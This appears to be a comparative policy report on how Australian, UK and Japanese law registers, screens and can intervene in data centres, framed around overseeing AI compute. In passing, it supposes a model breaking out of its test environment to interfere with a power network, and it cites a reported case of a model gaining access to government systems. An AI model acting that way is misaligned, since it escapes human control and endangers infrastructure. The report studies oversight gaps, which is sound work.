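The government can learn a data centre's location through the Act if someone sells the site and notifies the sale. These notifications would not cover sites that have not changed hands since January 2022. The new schedule would cover more sales but would not create a register of data centres' locations, power capacity or chips.

The Act is much better at establishing who controls a facility. Officials can examine who owns the buyer, including any foreign state, and can require documents while they decide. This goes further than the Cyber Bill's list of directors, but it leaves out owners who bought before the Act applied and those who built their own sites and never sold them.

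Officials do not routinely learn who uses a data centre's computers or for what. When reviewing a takeover, they could ask the operator for its customer list if the customers were relevant to the security risk. But the list would be out of date as soon as the operator took on a new customer.

The Act's main strength is the power to intervene. A final order can require people to do or stop doing specific things, and can appoint someone to supervise. Ministers who let a foreign fund buy a colocation operator could therefore require the operator to report any tenant that installed more than a certain number of AI chips, or to get permission before renting to one, provided the condition was necessary and proportionate to the security risk. This would amount to a know-your-customer duty for that company, but ministers could not impose it on a rival that was not being acquired.

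## Australia's register of data storage and processing assets

Australia already has a compulsory register of critical infrastructure that lists some data centres and their main owners. Its legal basis is the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (SOCI Act), which covers eleven sectors. Parliament added the data storage and processing sector in December 2021.

The SOCI Act began as a response to foreign ownership. The Department of Home Affairs, which runs the scheme, still describes the Act's purpose as managing the risks of espionage, sabotage and coercion that come with foreign involvement (Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on the Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act*). Officials therefore collect a lot of information about shareholders and very little about machines. Under the UK's Cyber Bill, whether a data centre is covered depends first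 on its power capacity, whereas the SOCI Act has no size threshold for data centres and covers them according to whose data they hold.

### The legal test

Section 12F of the Act defines a "critical data storage or processing asset". An asset can be a building, a network, a single computer or a program, so one hall of a data centre can qualify separately from the rest. It must meet six conditions:

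1. Its owner or operator provides data storage or processing as a commercial service.
2. The customer is a government body, or the organisation answerable for another critical infrastructure asset.
3. The service relates to "business critical data".
4. The asset's whole or primary use is to provide that service to such customers.
5. The provider knows this.
6. The asset does not already belong to another class of critical infrastructure, such as telecommunications.

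A colocation operator probably meets the first condition, because the definition covers any commercial service that "enables" customers to store data. The owner of an enterprise data centre does not meet this condition.

Government customers are the Commonwealth (the federal government), the states and territories, and corporations that any of them has set up by law. The other qualifying customers are "responsible entities", the organisations answerable under the Act for assets such as large electricity networks, critical banks and hospitals with general intensive care units.

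Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. It also includes information about a critical asset's research and development, operating systems, operation or emergency planning. The personal information category is the broadest because the data need not relate to infrastructure.

Critical asset status can also pass from one provider to another. A cloud provider that mainly serves federal agencies is the responsible entity for a critical asset, so it is a qualifying customer of the colocation operator whose hall it rents. On a plain reading, the hall can then be a critical asset too, if it holds business critical data. A lawyer might object that the Act calls the customer an "end-user" and that the cloud provider is not one.

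### How the provider finds out

The fifth condition requires actual knowledge, so an operator that should have guessed but did not know falls outside the definition. Colocation operators cannot see what is on their customers' machines, and without a further rule, many could truthfully say they did not know.

The Act therefore puts a duty on customers. A responsible entity that becomes aware that a commercial provider is storing or processing its business critical data must take reasonable steps to tell the provider this as soon as practicable. The maximum penalty is 50 penalty units, or 250 for a company, which is A$82,500 at the March 2026 rate of A$330 a unit.

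Under the Act, government customers do not have this duty unless they are also responsible for a critical asset. An operator will usually know that it has a contract with a federal department, but it may not know that the department's servers hold records on more than 20,000 people, and the department does not have to tell it.

### Two 20 MW data centres

Suppose a colocation operator runs a data centre in western Sydney with a rated IT load of 20 MW. A federal agency that pays benefits takes 12 MW, a bank classed as critical takes 6 MW, and a software company takes the remaining 2 MW. A second 20 MW data centre next door contains only AI chips, which one company uses to train its own models.

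| Condition | Shared data centre | AI training site |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial provider | Yes, the colocation operator | No if the developer runs the site, yes if it rents from an operator |
| Qualifying customer | Yes, the agency and the bank | No |
| Business critical data | Yes, benefit and account records | Quite possibly |
| Primary use | Yes, the agency alone takes 60% | No |
| Provider's knowledge | Yes, from its contracts and the bank's notice | There is nothing to know |
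| No other class applies | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Registrable | Not registrable |

The training site could easily meet the data condition, since text collected from the web may well contain personal information about 20,000 people. It does not qualify because the AI developer is neither a government body nor responsible for critical infrastructure. If the developer rented the building from a specialist operator, the answer to the first condition would change, but the site would still not qualify. The UK's Cyber Bill, by contrast, would cover the 20 MW site in both cases.

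Under the assumptions used for the UK thresholds, the site could hold 10,000 Blackwell-class chips and complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 116 days.

The shared data centre is harder to classify if the agency and the bank take 8 MW each. Neither then accounts for most of the site, and section 12F covers government customers and critical infrastructure customers in separate subsections. The Act does not define "primarily" or specify whether to add the two customers' shares together. The operator can avoid the problem by treating each customer's hall as a separate asset, in which case the agency's and the bank's halls qualify but the software company's does not.

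An AI developer could later meet the test by selling to the government. If it used the training site mainly to run a model that processed tax records for a federal department, it would be a commercial provider with a qualifying customer. If it used 2 MW for that work and kept 18 MW for training, at most the 2 MW would have to be registered.

The government can add other assets without a new Act. The Minister for Home Affairs can list an asset in the rules if it relates to one of the eleven sectors and is critical to social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must first consult the state or territory concerned. The minister can also secretly declare a particular asset critical if public knowledge of its status would be a risk. Both powers fit a data centre that the country depends on better than one whose product might be dangerous. A developer could argue that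 a site is not "critical to" national security merely because it might threaten that security.

### What goes on the register

The responsible entity, here the colocation operator, must file operational information, and each "direct interest holder" must file information about ownership and control. The Department of Home Affairs' *Registering a Critical Infrastructure Asset* (2025) defines a direct interest holder as anyone who holds at least 10% of the asset, counting associates' shares, or whose interest allows them to influence or control it. Signs of influence include a veto, the right to appoint a director or chief executive, and a say over major contracts or loans. Ordinary moneylenders do not have to file.

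The operator must state:

- where the asset is and what area it serves;
- its own name, business number, head office and country of incorporation, and those of any other operator;
- its chief executive's full name and citizenship;
- the arrangements under which others operate any part of the asset;
- the arrangements for certain kinds of data about the asset.

An interest holder must describe its stake and the influence it carries, and name anyone who can influence the holder. This lets officials trace a data centre through several holding companies to its ultimate owner. The department also uses the register to find suppliers that many critical assets share and to identify sites in the path of a cyclone.

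The answers on the registration form that would help most with overseeing AI computing are voluntary. The Department of Home Affairs' *Critical Infrastructure Asset Registration Form Guidance* (2025) invites operators to describe the asset, including its capacity, but allows them to answer "N/A". The question about key clients is also optional and offers only broad categories, such as "Federal Government" and "Other". The guidance does not mention chips.

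Officials get better information about the data from the customers' filings. An electricity network company that leaves sensitive data with a third party must give the third party's name, address and country of incorporation, describe the data, and name any cloud service involved. The government can therefore map which cloud providers critical services use. An AI developer would appear on that map only if it held such data for a critical service.

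Some critical assets are exempt from the register. The department's table lists banking assets among them, so the bank in the example does not register its own systems, but the company that houses its servers does register its own.

An operator has six months to register after an asset becomes critical. If the agency's contract made the Sydney site a critical asset on 1 March 2027, the operator would have until the end of August to register. After that, any change that makes the filed information wrong or incomplete must be reported to the department within 30 days. An investor that bought 12% of the site on 1 October would have until 31 October to file. A company does not have to supply information that it could not obtain despite using its best endeavours.

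### Who can see it

The Act forbids the department from publishing the register. Its contents are "protected information", and anyone who records, uses or discloses them without authority can go to prison for up to two years. Courts generally cannot order their disclosure.

The department may share the information with federal ministers responsible for national security, defence, law enforcement, foreign investment, tax, industry policy and several other subjects, and with their staff and officials, to help them do their jobs. An official working on AI in the industry department could therefore receive it. The department may also share it with state ministers for policing, emergencies and the relevant sector.

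The list of recipients does not include foreign governments. However, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, may disclose the information in carrying out any of its functions, so allies could still receive it.

Companies had good reason to fear that an ordinary conversation with an insurer or buyer might be a crime, and amendments in 2024 relaxed the secrecy rules for them. If a company produced information to comply with the Act, it may now disclose that information for its own business purposes or to keep an asset running. Researchers and the public still can't check how many data centres are on the register or how much AI computing power it leaves out, because the secrecy rules prevent it.

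### Incident reports and risk programmes

A registered operator must also report cyber incidents. If an incident has a significant impact on the asset's availability, the operator must report it within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, half the time that the UK's Cyber Bill allows for a first notice. It can report by phone and follow up in writing within 84 hours. The limit for less serious incidents is 72 hours. The theft of a tenant's model weights from a registered data centre could be reportable if the operator learned of it, because the Act covers harm to the confidentiality of information stored in an asset.

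The Act also requires a written risk management programme. The operator must identify hazards that pose a material risk to the site, reduce them as far as reasonably practicable, and send the government a board-approved report within 90 days of the end of each financial year. Since the 2024 amendments, officials can order the operator to fix a programme with serious deficiencies.

Home Affairs does not require the programme for a data centre that serves federal agencies if the operator holds a strategic-level certificate under the government's separate hosting certification framework. The operator must still report each year on why it is exempt and on any hazard that had a significant impact.

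The Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) also treats a data storage system as part of a critical asset if the entity responsible for the asset owns or operates the system, uses it in connection with the asset and keeps business critical data on it, and if a hazard to the system could harm the asset. A water company's server room can therefore come under the company's risk programme and incident reports, even though the company sells no data services. The Australian Government (2025) followed with amending rules, whose main schedules were timed to start no earlier than the Act's new telecommunications provisions, in April 2025. These changes do not cover an AI developer's private cluster, because the developer has no critical asset for the cluster to be part of.

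Heavier duties apply to "systems of national significance", a small group that the minister selects privately from the critical assets. Their operators may have to run cyber exercises and vulnerability tests. The department can also order them to install software that, for up to 12 months at a time, records how a computer is operating and sends the results to ASD. This is the closest thing in the Act to technical monitoring of a workload. The software may be used only to help decide whether one of the Act's powers is needed, and may not collect personal information.

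### Powers to question, direct and intervene

| Power | When the government can use it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information or documents | They are relevant to the Act's powers or functions over a critical asset | Officials must consider the cost to the company |
| Ministerial direction | An act or omission connected with a critical asset risks harming security | Good-faith negotiation, an adverse security assessment, no other regulatory route, and normally 28 days' notice |
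| Action direction in a serious incident | The incident affects, or is likely to affect, a critical asset and may seriously harm the country | The company is unwilling or unable to respond, and the order is necessary, proportionate and feasible |
| Intervention by ASD | The same, but only for a cyber incident | An action direction would not work, and the prime minister and defence minister agree |

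Under the powers in the last row, ASD staff may enter premises, copy or delete data, alter how a machine works, and disconnect or remove it. Police may use reasonable force against property to help them, but nobody may use force against a person. An authorisation for the incident powers lasts up to 20 days, and the minister can renew it. Companies normally get 24 hours to comment on a draft authorisation, unless the delay would defeat its purpose.

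Most of these powers stop at the boundary of the section 12F test. The department can demand documents only from the operators and main owners of critical assets, so it could not use this power to ask the AI training site how many chips it had. (Ofcom could put that question to almost anyone under the UK Bill.)

The action direction can apply to a much wider class of assets. Once an incident threatens a critical asset, the minister can authorise orders about "critical infrastructure sector assets", which include anything relating to one of the eleven sectors. Suppose a model in training at the second Sydney site broke out of its test environment and began to interfere with an electricity network. If the developer rented the site, the minister could authorise an order telling the operator to cut off the machines, because a commercial data centre relates to the data storage and processing sector.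 But a developer that owned the building and sold no services could argue that its site related to no sector.

This is similar to the shutdown power that Lord Clement-Jones proposed for the UK. The Australian version is better because it can apply when an incident is imminent, before any network has suffered harm, and because refusing an order is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years. But it has the same basic limit, because the minister cannot act until an incident threatens critical infrastructure, however dangerous a model is.

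The Act's definition of a cyber incident may not cover incidents caused by an AI agent acting without instructions. The definition depends on unauthorised access or interference, which the Act explains in terms of what "a person" is entitled to do. A court might treat the agent's developer as that person, but the wording does not settle the matter. This uncertainty still affects ASD's intervention, but it no longer affects action directions, which the 2024 amendments extended from cyber incidents to serious incidents of any kind.

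*Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) reports a case that may have tested these limits, in which an internal OpenAI model gained access to Australian government systems. Systems owned by the Commonwealth are not critical infrastructure assets unless the minister has listed or declared them, so an attack on them might not trigger the incident powers. If the model was running abroad, ASD could have protected the Australian systems but would have had no practical way to shut the model down.

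Any use of the incident directions must be reported to Parliament's intelligence committee, and the department's annual report must give the number of authorisations, directions and notices. No order to a data centre under these powers has become public.

### Foreign buyers and builders

Australia screens foreign investment under a different law, the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, but uses definitions from the SOCI Act. Since January 2021 a foreign investor has needed the Treasurer's approval to take a direct interest, usually 10% or more, in a "national security business", whatever the price. Under the regulations, that term includes a business that is the responsible entity for a critical infrastructure asset or holds a direct interest in one. Parliament therefore also widened investment screening when it brought data centres into the SOCI Act.

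A Canadian pension fund would need Australian approval before buying 12% of the company that operates the shared Sydney data centre. The UK makes approval mandatory only for stakes above 25%. A foreign company also needs Australian approval to start a national security business, so it cannot avoid the check by building a new data centre for federal agencies, though it might be able to in the UK.

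Because the register is secret, buyers cannot look up whether a data centre is on it. The test under the regulations is therefore whether the target's status is public knowledge or could be found through reasonable inquiries. In practice, a buyer has to ask the seller who its customers are, so the seller needs to have that information.

The AI training site would not be a national security business merely because of its size or chips, but other rules could still apply. Foreign investors generally need approval to buy vacant commercial land, whatever its price, so an American developer would probably need approval to buy an empty field for a data centre. The Treasurer also has up to ten years to call in some other investments on national security grounds, twice as long as British ministers have.

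The Treasurer can attach conditions to an approval, and these could in principle require a foreign developer to report what it installed. But an Australian company that builds the same cluster on land it already owns would face no such review, and neither would a foreign customer that rents computing time.

### A "toothless" Act

The Act required an independent review, and Jill Slay, a cyber security academic, carried it out between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the Australian Government. She delivered the Department of Home Affairs' *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) to the minister on 2 February, and the government published it on 25 March.

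Slay found that the Act had made boards more aware of the risks and given the government a better view of incidents, but that it was too complex and full of duplication, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Slay was more critical of enforcement, and iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"* reports that companies saw penalties as a "cost of doing business". This is plausible, given that the maximum penalty for failing to register is A$82,500. The UK's Cyber Bill sets a far higher maximum for the equivalent failure.

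Slay also recommended bringing AI services and cloud providers more clearly within the law, as others had. The *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review* (2026) cited the dependence of health care and financial decisions on AI services hosted in the United States, and a June 2021 outage at the internet company Akamai that disabled three of Australia's four major banks for four hours. This argument is about losing access to AI, so it would justify covering a model that hospitals rely on but not one still in training.

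On the day it published the review, the government proposed stronger powers, described in another note by Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Before giving a direction, the minister would need tailored advice from the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, instead of a formal adverse assessment. The minister would also have to consider whether another regulator could deal with the problem better, but would no longer have to be satisfied that none could. The maximum fine for a company that disobeyed a direction would rise from A$412,500 to A$3.3 million.

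Two of the proposed powers could matter for data centres:

- The minister could impose conditions on a company whose ownership or governance created a material security risk, such as security-cleared directors, access controls or audits.
- The minister could order companies to stop using a particular vendor's products or to isolate them.

The proposed power to impose conditions would not require a sale, whereas UK ministers attach conditions to acquisitions. But it would apply only to companies that already have to register, and the stated trigger is who controls them, not what computing their tenants do. None of these changes was in the Act as it stood on 4 June 2026. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes them as the first in a series that would lead to a full restructuring.

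### Complaints about cost and overlap

Home Affairs also proposed tougher rules for risk management programmes, covering background checks, supply chains and cyber security. The rules would apply to a list of high-risk assets in energy, water, broadcasting, internet domain names and freight. Data storage and processing is not on the list, so data centres would keep their existing duties. This is odd because many of the listed industries rely on data centres, although those industries would have to examine their major suppliers.

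More than 60 organisations responded to the first version of these rules. They broadly supported the aims but worried about the cost and the timetable. In response, the department extended the deadline for the main cyber security improvements from 18 to 24 months, allowed alternatives where old systems could not support the required login security, and dropped a proposal to specify risks for companies to address. It also confirmed that it would not publish a list of approved or banned vendors, which leaves each company to judge its own suppliers.

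Overlap between rules is harder to fix by changing a date. Gilbert + Tobin point out that the supply chain rules resemble a standard that the financial regulator already applies to banks, and the hosting certificate partly overlaps with a data centre's risk programme. The Act lets the government exempt companies that another law already covers, but Slay proposed restructuring the whole Act and removing the duplication. Data centre operators that fill in similar forms for several agencies would probably support that.

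### Standards for AI data centres

A separate policy applies specifically to large AI data centres. The government issued non-binding expectations for their developers early in 2026, then decided to replace them with mandatory national standards, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the change on 15 July. Operators of large sites would have to put as much power into the grid as they used, and a new Office of AI would coordinate the government's work (Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026)).

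The power requirement soon met resistance (SBS News, *Australia wants more data centres*, August 2026). In September, the prime minister's department went ahead with a consultation on AI training and large data centres (PM&C, *Getting it right*, 2026).

Mills reports that the standards would apply above 30 MW, with a further tier at 100 MW, and that the government expects to legislate in early 2027. The thresholds could easily change before then. A 30 MW threshold would exclude the 20 MW training site, and a site just under 30 MW could hold about 15,000 Blackwell-class chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 77 days.

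Most of the proposed rules concern electricity and water. But the consultation also covers the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). If both subjects stay in the same law, Australia could use it to ask the operator of a large training site about its power supply and its models. The SOCI register does not currently allow this.

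### The four questions in Australia

The government has the street address of every properly registered data centre. It may not know a site's capacity, because that answer is optional, and the form has no question about AI chips. A data centre that only trains models for one private company does not have to be on the register.

Australia's register identifies who controls a site better than anything the UK has or plans. Officials receive the names of owners with stakes of 10% or more and of those who can influence them, with updates within 30 days. The UK's register would list directors but not shareholders.

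Officials can learn in broad terms that a registered data centre serves banks or agencies, and critical infrastructure companies must name the providers that hold their sensitive data. Officials do not routinely learn who rents AI chips or what those customers run. They might obtain a tenant list by demanding documents from a registered operator, if the list was relevant to one of the Act's powers. Software installed on a system of national significance could reveal more, but only at the few sites the minister has selected.

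During an emergency that threatens critical infrastructure, the power to intervene is strong and can extend to commercial data centres outside the register. Otherwise, the minister can intervene only if there is a risk to "security", which the Act defines by reference to ASIO's work on threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference. That test might cover a foreign state that used a registered data centre to train a model for cyberattacks, but probably not an Australian company that carelessly trained a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

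## Japan's rules for cloud services, essential infrastructure and foreign investors

Parts of three laws apply to data centres in Japan, which has no size threshold for them like the one in the UK's Cyber Bill and no register of them like Australia's. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 (ESPA) funds domestic cloud computing and lets ministries check the suppliers of banks, power companies and other essential services. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA) screens foreign investors. A newer cyber defence law requires essential services to tell the government which important computers they use.

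Almost 90% of Japan's data centre floor space was in the Tokyo and Osaka areas in 2023, according to a law firm's guide (Fukutomi and Sawa, 2026, *Oh-Ebashi Newsletter 2026 Spring Issue*). The government wants to spread the industry out in case of a major disaster, and plans several new gigawatt-scale hubs. Its policy on data centres has so far mostly been about where to build and how to power them.

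### Subsidies for domestic AI computing

ESPA has four parts, on critical products, essential infrastructure, advanced technology and secret patents. The first two matter for compute.

The government can designate a product as a "specified critical product" if the population or the economy depends on it, Japan relies too heavily on outside supply or may come to, and actions from outside could plausibly interrupt that supply. Computer programs count as products. The first list, in December 2022, included cloud programs along with semiconductors, batteries and fertiliser. The list has since grown to 16 products.

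Domestic companies have only about 30% of Japan's market for basic cloud services, according to *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) responded by subsidising five projects, all of which rent graphics processors to AI developers through the cloud:

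| Recipient | Maximum subsidy (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
| KDDI | 10.24 |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 7.70 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 |
| Total | about 72.5 |

Sakura Internet's share is more than two-thirds of the total and could pay for a large cluster. If the subsidy covers half the cost, and each Blackwell-class chip costs ¥8 million including its share of the servers, network and building, Sakura could install about 12,500 chips. On the assumptions used earlier for the UK thresholds, these would need about 25 MW and could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months. The assumed subsidy rate and chip cost are rough, but the state is clearly helping to pay for machines that could train an advanced model.

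To get a subsidy, a company submits a plan for securing supply, and the minister in charge of the product certifies it. The plan must include the company's goals, timetable, organisation and funding. The company must then report on its progress every financial year, and the minister can withdraw certification if the company stops following the plan. METI and the Cabinet Office jointly analyse these progress reports, according to *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026), a report by the government's expert council on economic security law (経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議).

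These reports are meant to show whether the company is adding the capacity it promised. The Act does not require the company to name its customers or describe the models they train. Applicants for some products must also take measures to stop technology leaking abroad, but the expert council lists only five such products, which include semiconductors but not cloud programs.

METI has other ways to learn about the industry. It planned a study group with the five recipients and AIST, a national research institute, on Japan's strategy for AI computing. Article 48 of the Act also lets the minister ask any company that produces, imports or sells a designated product about the product's supply, but the company only has to make an effort to answer.

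If private companies can no longer provide a critical product, the government can acquire the facilities and pay a company to run them until supply recovers. It completed the necessary rules in 2025. In principle, the government could use this power to keep an AI cluster running after its owner failed, but not to stop a training run.

### The review of essential infrastructure

The second part of the Act is meant to stop anyone outside Japan from disrupting services such as electricity, railways and banking through the equipment they rely on or the companies that maintain it. Ministries designate the most important operators in each sector and publish their names. A designated operator must file a plan before it installs certain critical equipment from another company or outsources the equipment's maintenance.

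The system began in May 2024 and covers 15 sectors: electricity, gas, oil, water, railways, road freight, ocean freight, aviation, airports, ports, telecoms, broadcasting, post, finance and credit cards. Ministries had received 972 filings by March 2025 and had designated 257 operators by July 2025, which works out to just under four filings per operator.

Japan's essential infrastructure rules do not list data centres or cloud services as a sector. A company that runs them can still be designated because of another business. KDDI, for example, receives the cloud subsidies and is a designated telecoms operator, but its filing duties concern the equipment behind its telecoms services. A company that only runs data centres has no filing duty of its own.

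### A bank moves its core system to a foreign cloud

Japan's Cabinet Office (2023) set the criteria for financial companies in an order. A bank qualifies for designation if it has averaged at least ¥10 trillion in deposits, 10 million accounts or 10,000 cash machines over three years. Its critical equipment consists of the information systems that it needs to take deposits, lend and transfer money, and whose failure could seriously disrupt that work. It also includes the underlying systems that these run on.

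Suppose a designated bank with ¥15 trillion in deposits wants to move its core banking system from its own machines to an American cloud provider. The provider would supply and maintain the servers, so the bank's plan would probably have to cover both installation and maintenance.

The plan describes the system, when it will go into service, and who supplies it and its main components. The rules require detailed information about each supplier:

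- its name, address and country of incorporation;
- shareholders with at least 5% of the votes;
- the names, dates of birth and nationalities of its directors;
- any foreign government that accounts for a quarter or more of its sales;
- where it makes the equipment.

If the bank outsources maintenance, it must also identify the contractor and any subcontractors and explain how it manages the risks. Under ESPA, designated operators must guard against unauthorised changes to the equipment and interruptions to the service, and check whether suppliers have broken laws or contracts, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The expert council gives examples from reviews, including access controls and locked rooms where suppliers develop or make the equipment.

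If the financial regulator accepts the plan on 1 March, the bank cannot start using the new system before the end of the month, because Article 52 of the Act sets a 30-day waiting period. The regulator can shorten the wait or extend it to as much as four months, to the end of June.

During that time, officials decide whether there is a serious risk that someone outside Japan could use the system to disrupt banking. If they think there is, they can recommend that the bank change or abandon the plan. The bank has ten days to say whether it accepts. If it refuses without a good reason, or fails to reply, the regulator can order it to comply. Disobeying the order, or installing the system without filing, is punishable by up to two years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million.

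The cloud provider files nothing with the regulator and receives no order from it. The regulator might tell the bank to choose another provider, keep the encryption keys in Japan or restrict the provider's remote access, and the bank would have to renegotiate the contract. If the provider refused, the bank would have to find another one, but the provider could keep serving every other customer in the same building.

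If the cloud provider rents its hall from a colocation operator, the government's oversight of the building is even less direct. The filing covers companies that supply or maintain the information system and its components, so an operator that supplies only space, power and cooling may not appear in it. Australia's test also depends on the customer, but there a qualifying customer can make the data centre itself subject to registration.

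The government can still intervene after approving a system. Kimi Onoda, the economic security minister, told the Diet (Japan's parliament) in May 2026 that ministries could make recommendations to operators afterwards if necessary, according to 内閣官房's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026), the Cabinet Secretariat's record of the debates. This is useful if a provider changes owners or someone discovers a serious flaw. The expert council counts filings but not recommendations or orders, so it is hard to tell how often officials have issued either. Some companies may change their plans during informal talks, which would keep both numbers low.

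### What companies objected to

Operators complained that filing was a heavy burden, and some of their complaints were about design faults in the rules. Newly designated operators did not have to file for six months, but they could not file early either. Those that wanted to install equipment just after the six months ended had to rush their paperwork, and officials had to rush the review.

The law requires companies to file before equipment goes into service, but in large computer projects they may have already bought and installed it by then. If the regulator objects to a supplier at that point, the company loses its investment and has to break a contract. The expert council recommended that companies and officials consult earlier. This should help, but it also moves more of the decision into conversations that leave no public record.

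The third complaint is the most relevant to cloud services. An operator doesn't have to file if it or a subsidiary supplies the equipment. But a bank may write its own banking software and run it on another company's servers and operating system. In such cases, some operators named the maker of a component as the supplier of the whole system, which did not match their contracts and made the maker answerable for risks outside its control. The council wanted the law to state clearly that the operator must file when outsiders supply the components. Without that rule, a bank could argue that a system on a foreign cloud was its own product.

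The council also suggested letting operators confirm suppliers' shareholdings up to six months before filing, instead of the current two. It asked the government to consider electronic filing and fewer supporting documents.

Onoda accepted that the state could not simply impose burdens on private companies. The government had set up advice desks, surveyed operators and updated its guidance, and Onoda promised further changes to the detailed rules. Article 5 of the Act requires the government to keep regulation to the necessary minimum. Four filings a year is not many for a large bank or railway company, but one filing may involve dozens of suppliers.

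### The 2026 amendment

The Diet passed amendments to ESPA on 10 June 2026, and the government promulgated them on 17 June as Act No. 38. Under the Act, most provisions must take effect within a year of promulgation, by mid-June 2027, on a date the government sets. Under the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill (*経済安全保障推進法及び株式会社国際協力銀行法の一部を改正する法律案の概要*), provisions would take effect in stages, between one month and 18 months after promulgation.

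The amendments extend the subsidy system to services that are essential to a critical product. The expert council's examples are launching satellites and laying undersea cables, which matter to data centres. The service must be used exclusively for the critical product, so general transport does not count. Ministers will also be able to ask suppliers, lenders and others to cooperate when supply is at risk. Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) reports that the state will take on some of the risk of important projects overseas, and that a government research institute will house a new think tank.

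Medical care becomes the 16th essential infrastructure sector. The first designations will include the national body that runs shared medical records and electronic prescriptions. The government also expects to designate at least one leading hospital in each region when the new rules start, and at least one in each of Japan's 47 prefectures within about three years. Hospitals worried about the cost, which they cannot pass on because the state sets most of their prices. The health ministry replied that it would apply the rules only to hospitals that needed them, give those hospitals time to prepare and offer individual advice.

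A designated hospital that moves its patient records to a cloud provider will probably have to file a plan, as the bank does. More cloud providers will therefore go through a review, but only of their work for those hospitals. The amendments also fix the six-month gap by letting newly designated operators file immediately.

The Diet did not enact rules on data security. In January the expert council had called for work on measures to protect the large amounts of data in data centres and clouds. One possible measure was to find out from operators where Japan's data centres were and how the business worked. The council cited the EU's NIS 2 Directive and Australia's SOCI Act as examples, but it wanted to avoid holding back investment in new data centres and recommended further study.

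That proposal strongly suggests that the Japanese government lacks a reliable list of data centres. Onoda told the Diet in April that the government would continue to study data security. The lower house then added a clause requiring the government to examine "promptly" what measures it needs to prevent economic activity from endangering the country, and to act on the results. The clause took effect on 17 June, but it does not mention data centres or set a deadline.

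Legislators discussed advanced AI as a threat to infrastructure. Committees in both houses passed resolutions that named Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an example of AI that could make cyberattacks more dangerous. They asked the government to consider whether the review of essential infrastructure was sufficient against such attacks, but did not address who trains these models or where.

The government now plans another bill for 2027. Organisations with large amounts of sensitive personal data would have to notify the state before passing it to others or storing it in an outside cloud or data centre, according to RYT9, a Thai news site that summarised a Kyodo news agency report in October 2026. The duty might apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals. Experts were also likely to discuss supervising the data centre and cloud operators themselves.

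Later that month, *政府、データセンター・クラウドに安全認証制度を創設へ* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reported that the government would create a security certification scheme for data centres and clouds, amid discussion of excluding Chinese and Russian operators. The scheme could be the first Japanese rule aimed directly at data centres. Its value for overseeing AI would depend on whether certification was compulsory and whether it covered sites that hold no sensitive data, such as a cluster that only trains models.

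### Foreign investors and the 1% rule

Under FEFTA, most foreign investors can invest first and report afterwards. In designated sectors, they must notify the government in advance and wait.

The law applies when a foreign investor's stake in a listed company in a designated sector reaches 1% of shares or votes. For unlisted companies, it applies to almost any purchase of shares. The law also covers some actions by existing shareholders, such as appointing a director, proposing the transfer of a business or agreeing to vote together.

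Investors file through the Bank of Japan. The finance ministry and the ministry responsible for the industry normally have 30 days to review the investment, but they can shorten this period or extend it to five months. They can order an investor to change or abandon the investment.

A 1% threshold would cover many pension funds, so passive investors can use an exemption. To qualify, they must not take a board seat, propose the transfer of a business or gain access to sensitive non-public technology. Financial institutions get a broader exemption, while other investors face stricter limits in "core" sectors, the most sensitive of the designated sectors. An investor that breaks the conditions can lose the exemption retroactively. Changes in May 2025 narrowed the exemption for certain investors and companies.

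The designated sectors are defined by type of business, so whether a data centre is covered does not depend on its power or number of chips. Information processing services, software and integrated circuit manufacturing have been on the list since 2019. The list therefore covers cloud providers and chipmakers, and probably most data centre operators, although one that supplied only space and electricity could argue that it processes no information. Fukutomi and Sawa record that the government has since expanded the core sectors to include makers of fibre-optic cable, chip manufacturing equipment, and the parts and materials used in that equipment.

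Japan's screening of foreign investment may come to cover fewer data centres and cloud services. Advance notifications rose from 594 in the 2018 financial year to 2,093 in 2024, while the government was trying to attract more foreign investment. In January 2026 its advisory council on foreign exchange recommended limiting the designated information technology businesses to those that are important for purposes such as cyber security. A narrower list would spare investors in harmless software companies from having to notify the government. But if officials judged importance only by the effect of a cyberattack, a site used to train AI models for one private company might drop off the list.

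### The reform of 29 May 2026

The Diet enacted a broader reform of FEFTA on 29 May 2026. The reform will take effect within a year of promulgation, on a date the government has to set, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Japan's Foreign Investment Law* (2026).

The most important change for data centres is that the reform will cover indirect purchases, in which a foreign investor gains influence over a Japanese company by buying the foreign company that owns its shares. The investor will have to notify the government if it acquires at least half of the votes in the foreign company or gains control of its board through an agreement, provided that the foreign company's stake in the Japanese business is large enough. The required stake is expected to be 50% for ordinary investors, but may be as low as 1% for "high-risk" investors, such as some state funds and companies that must cooperate with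 foreign intelligence services.

The table applies these rules to a Japanese data centre operator in a designated sector:

| Deal | Today | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign fund buys 2% of the listed operator and wants a board seat | Advance notification | Advance notification |
| A foreign fund buys 60% of a Singaporean company that owns 55% of the operator | Generally no notification | Advance notification |
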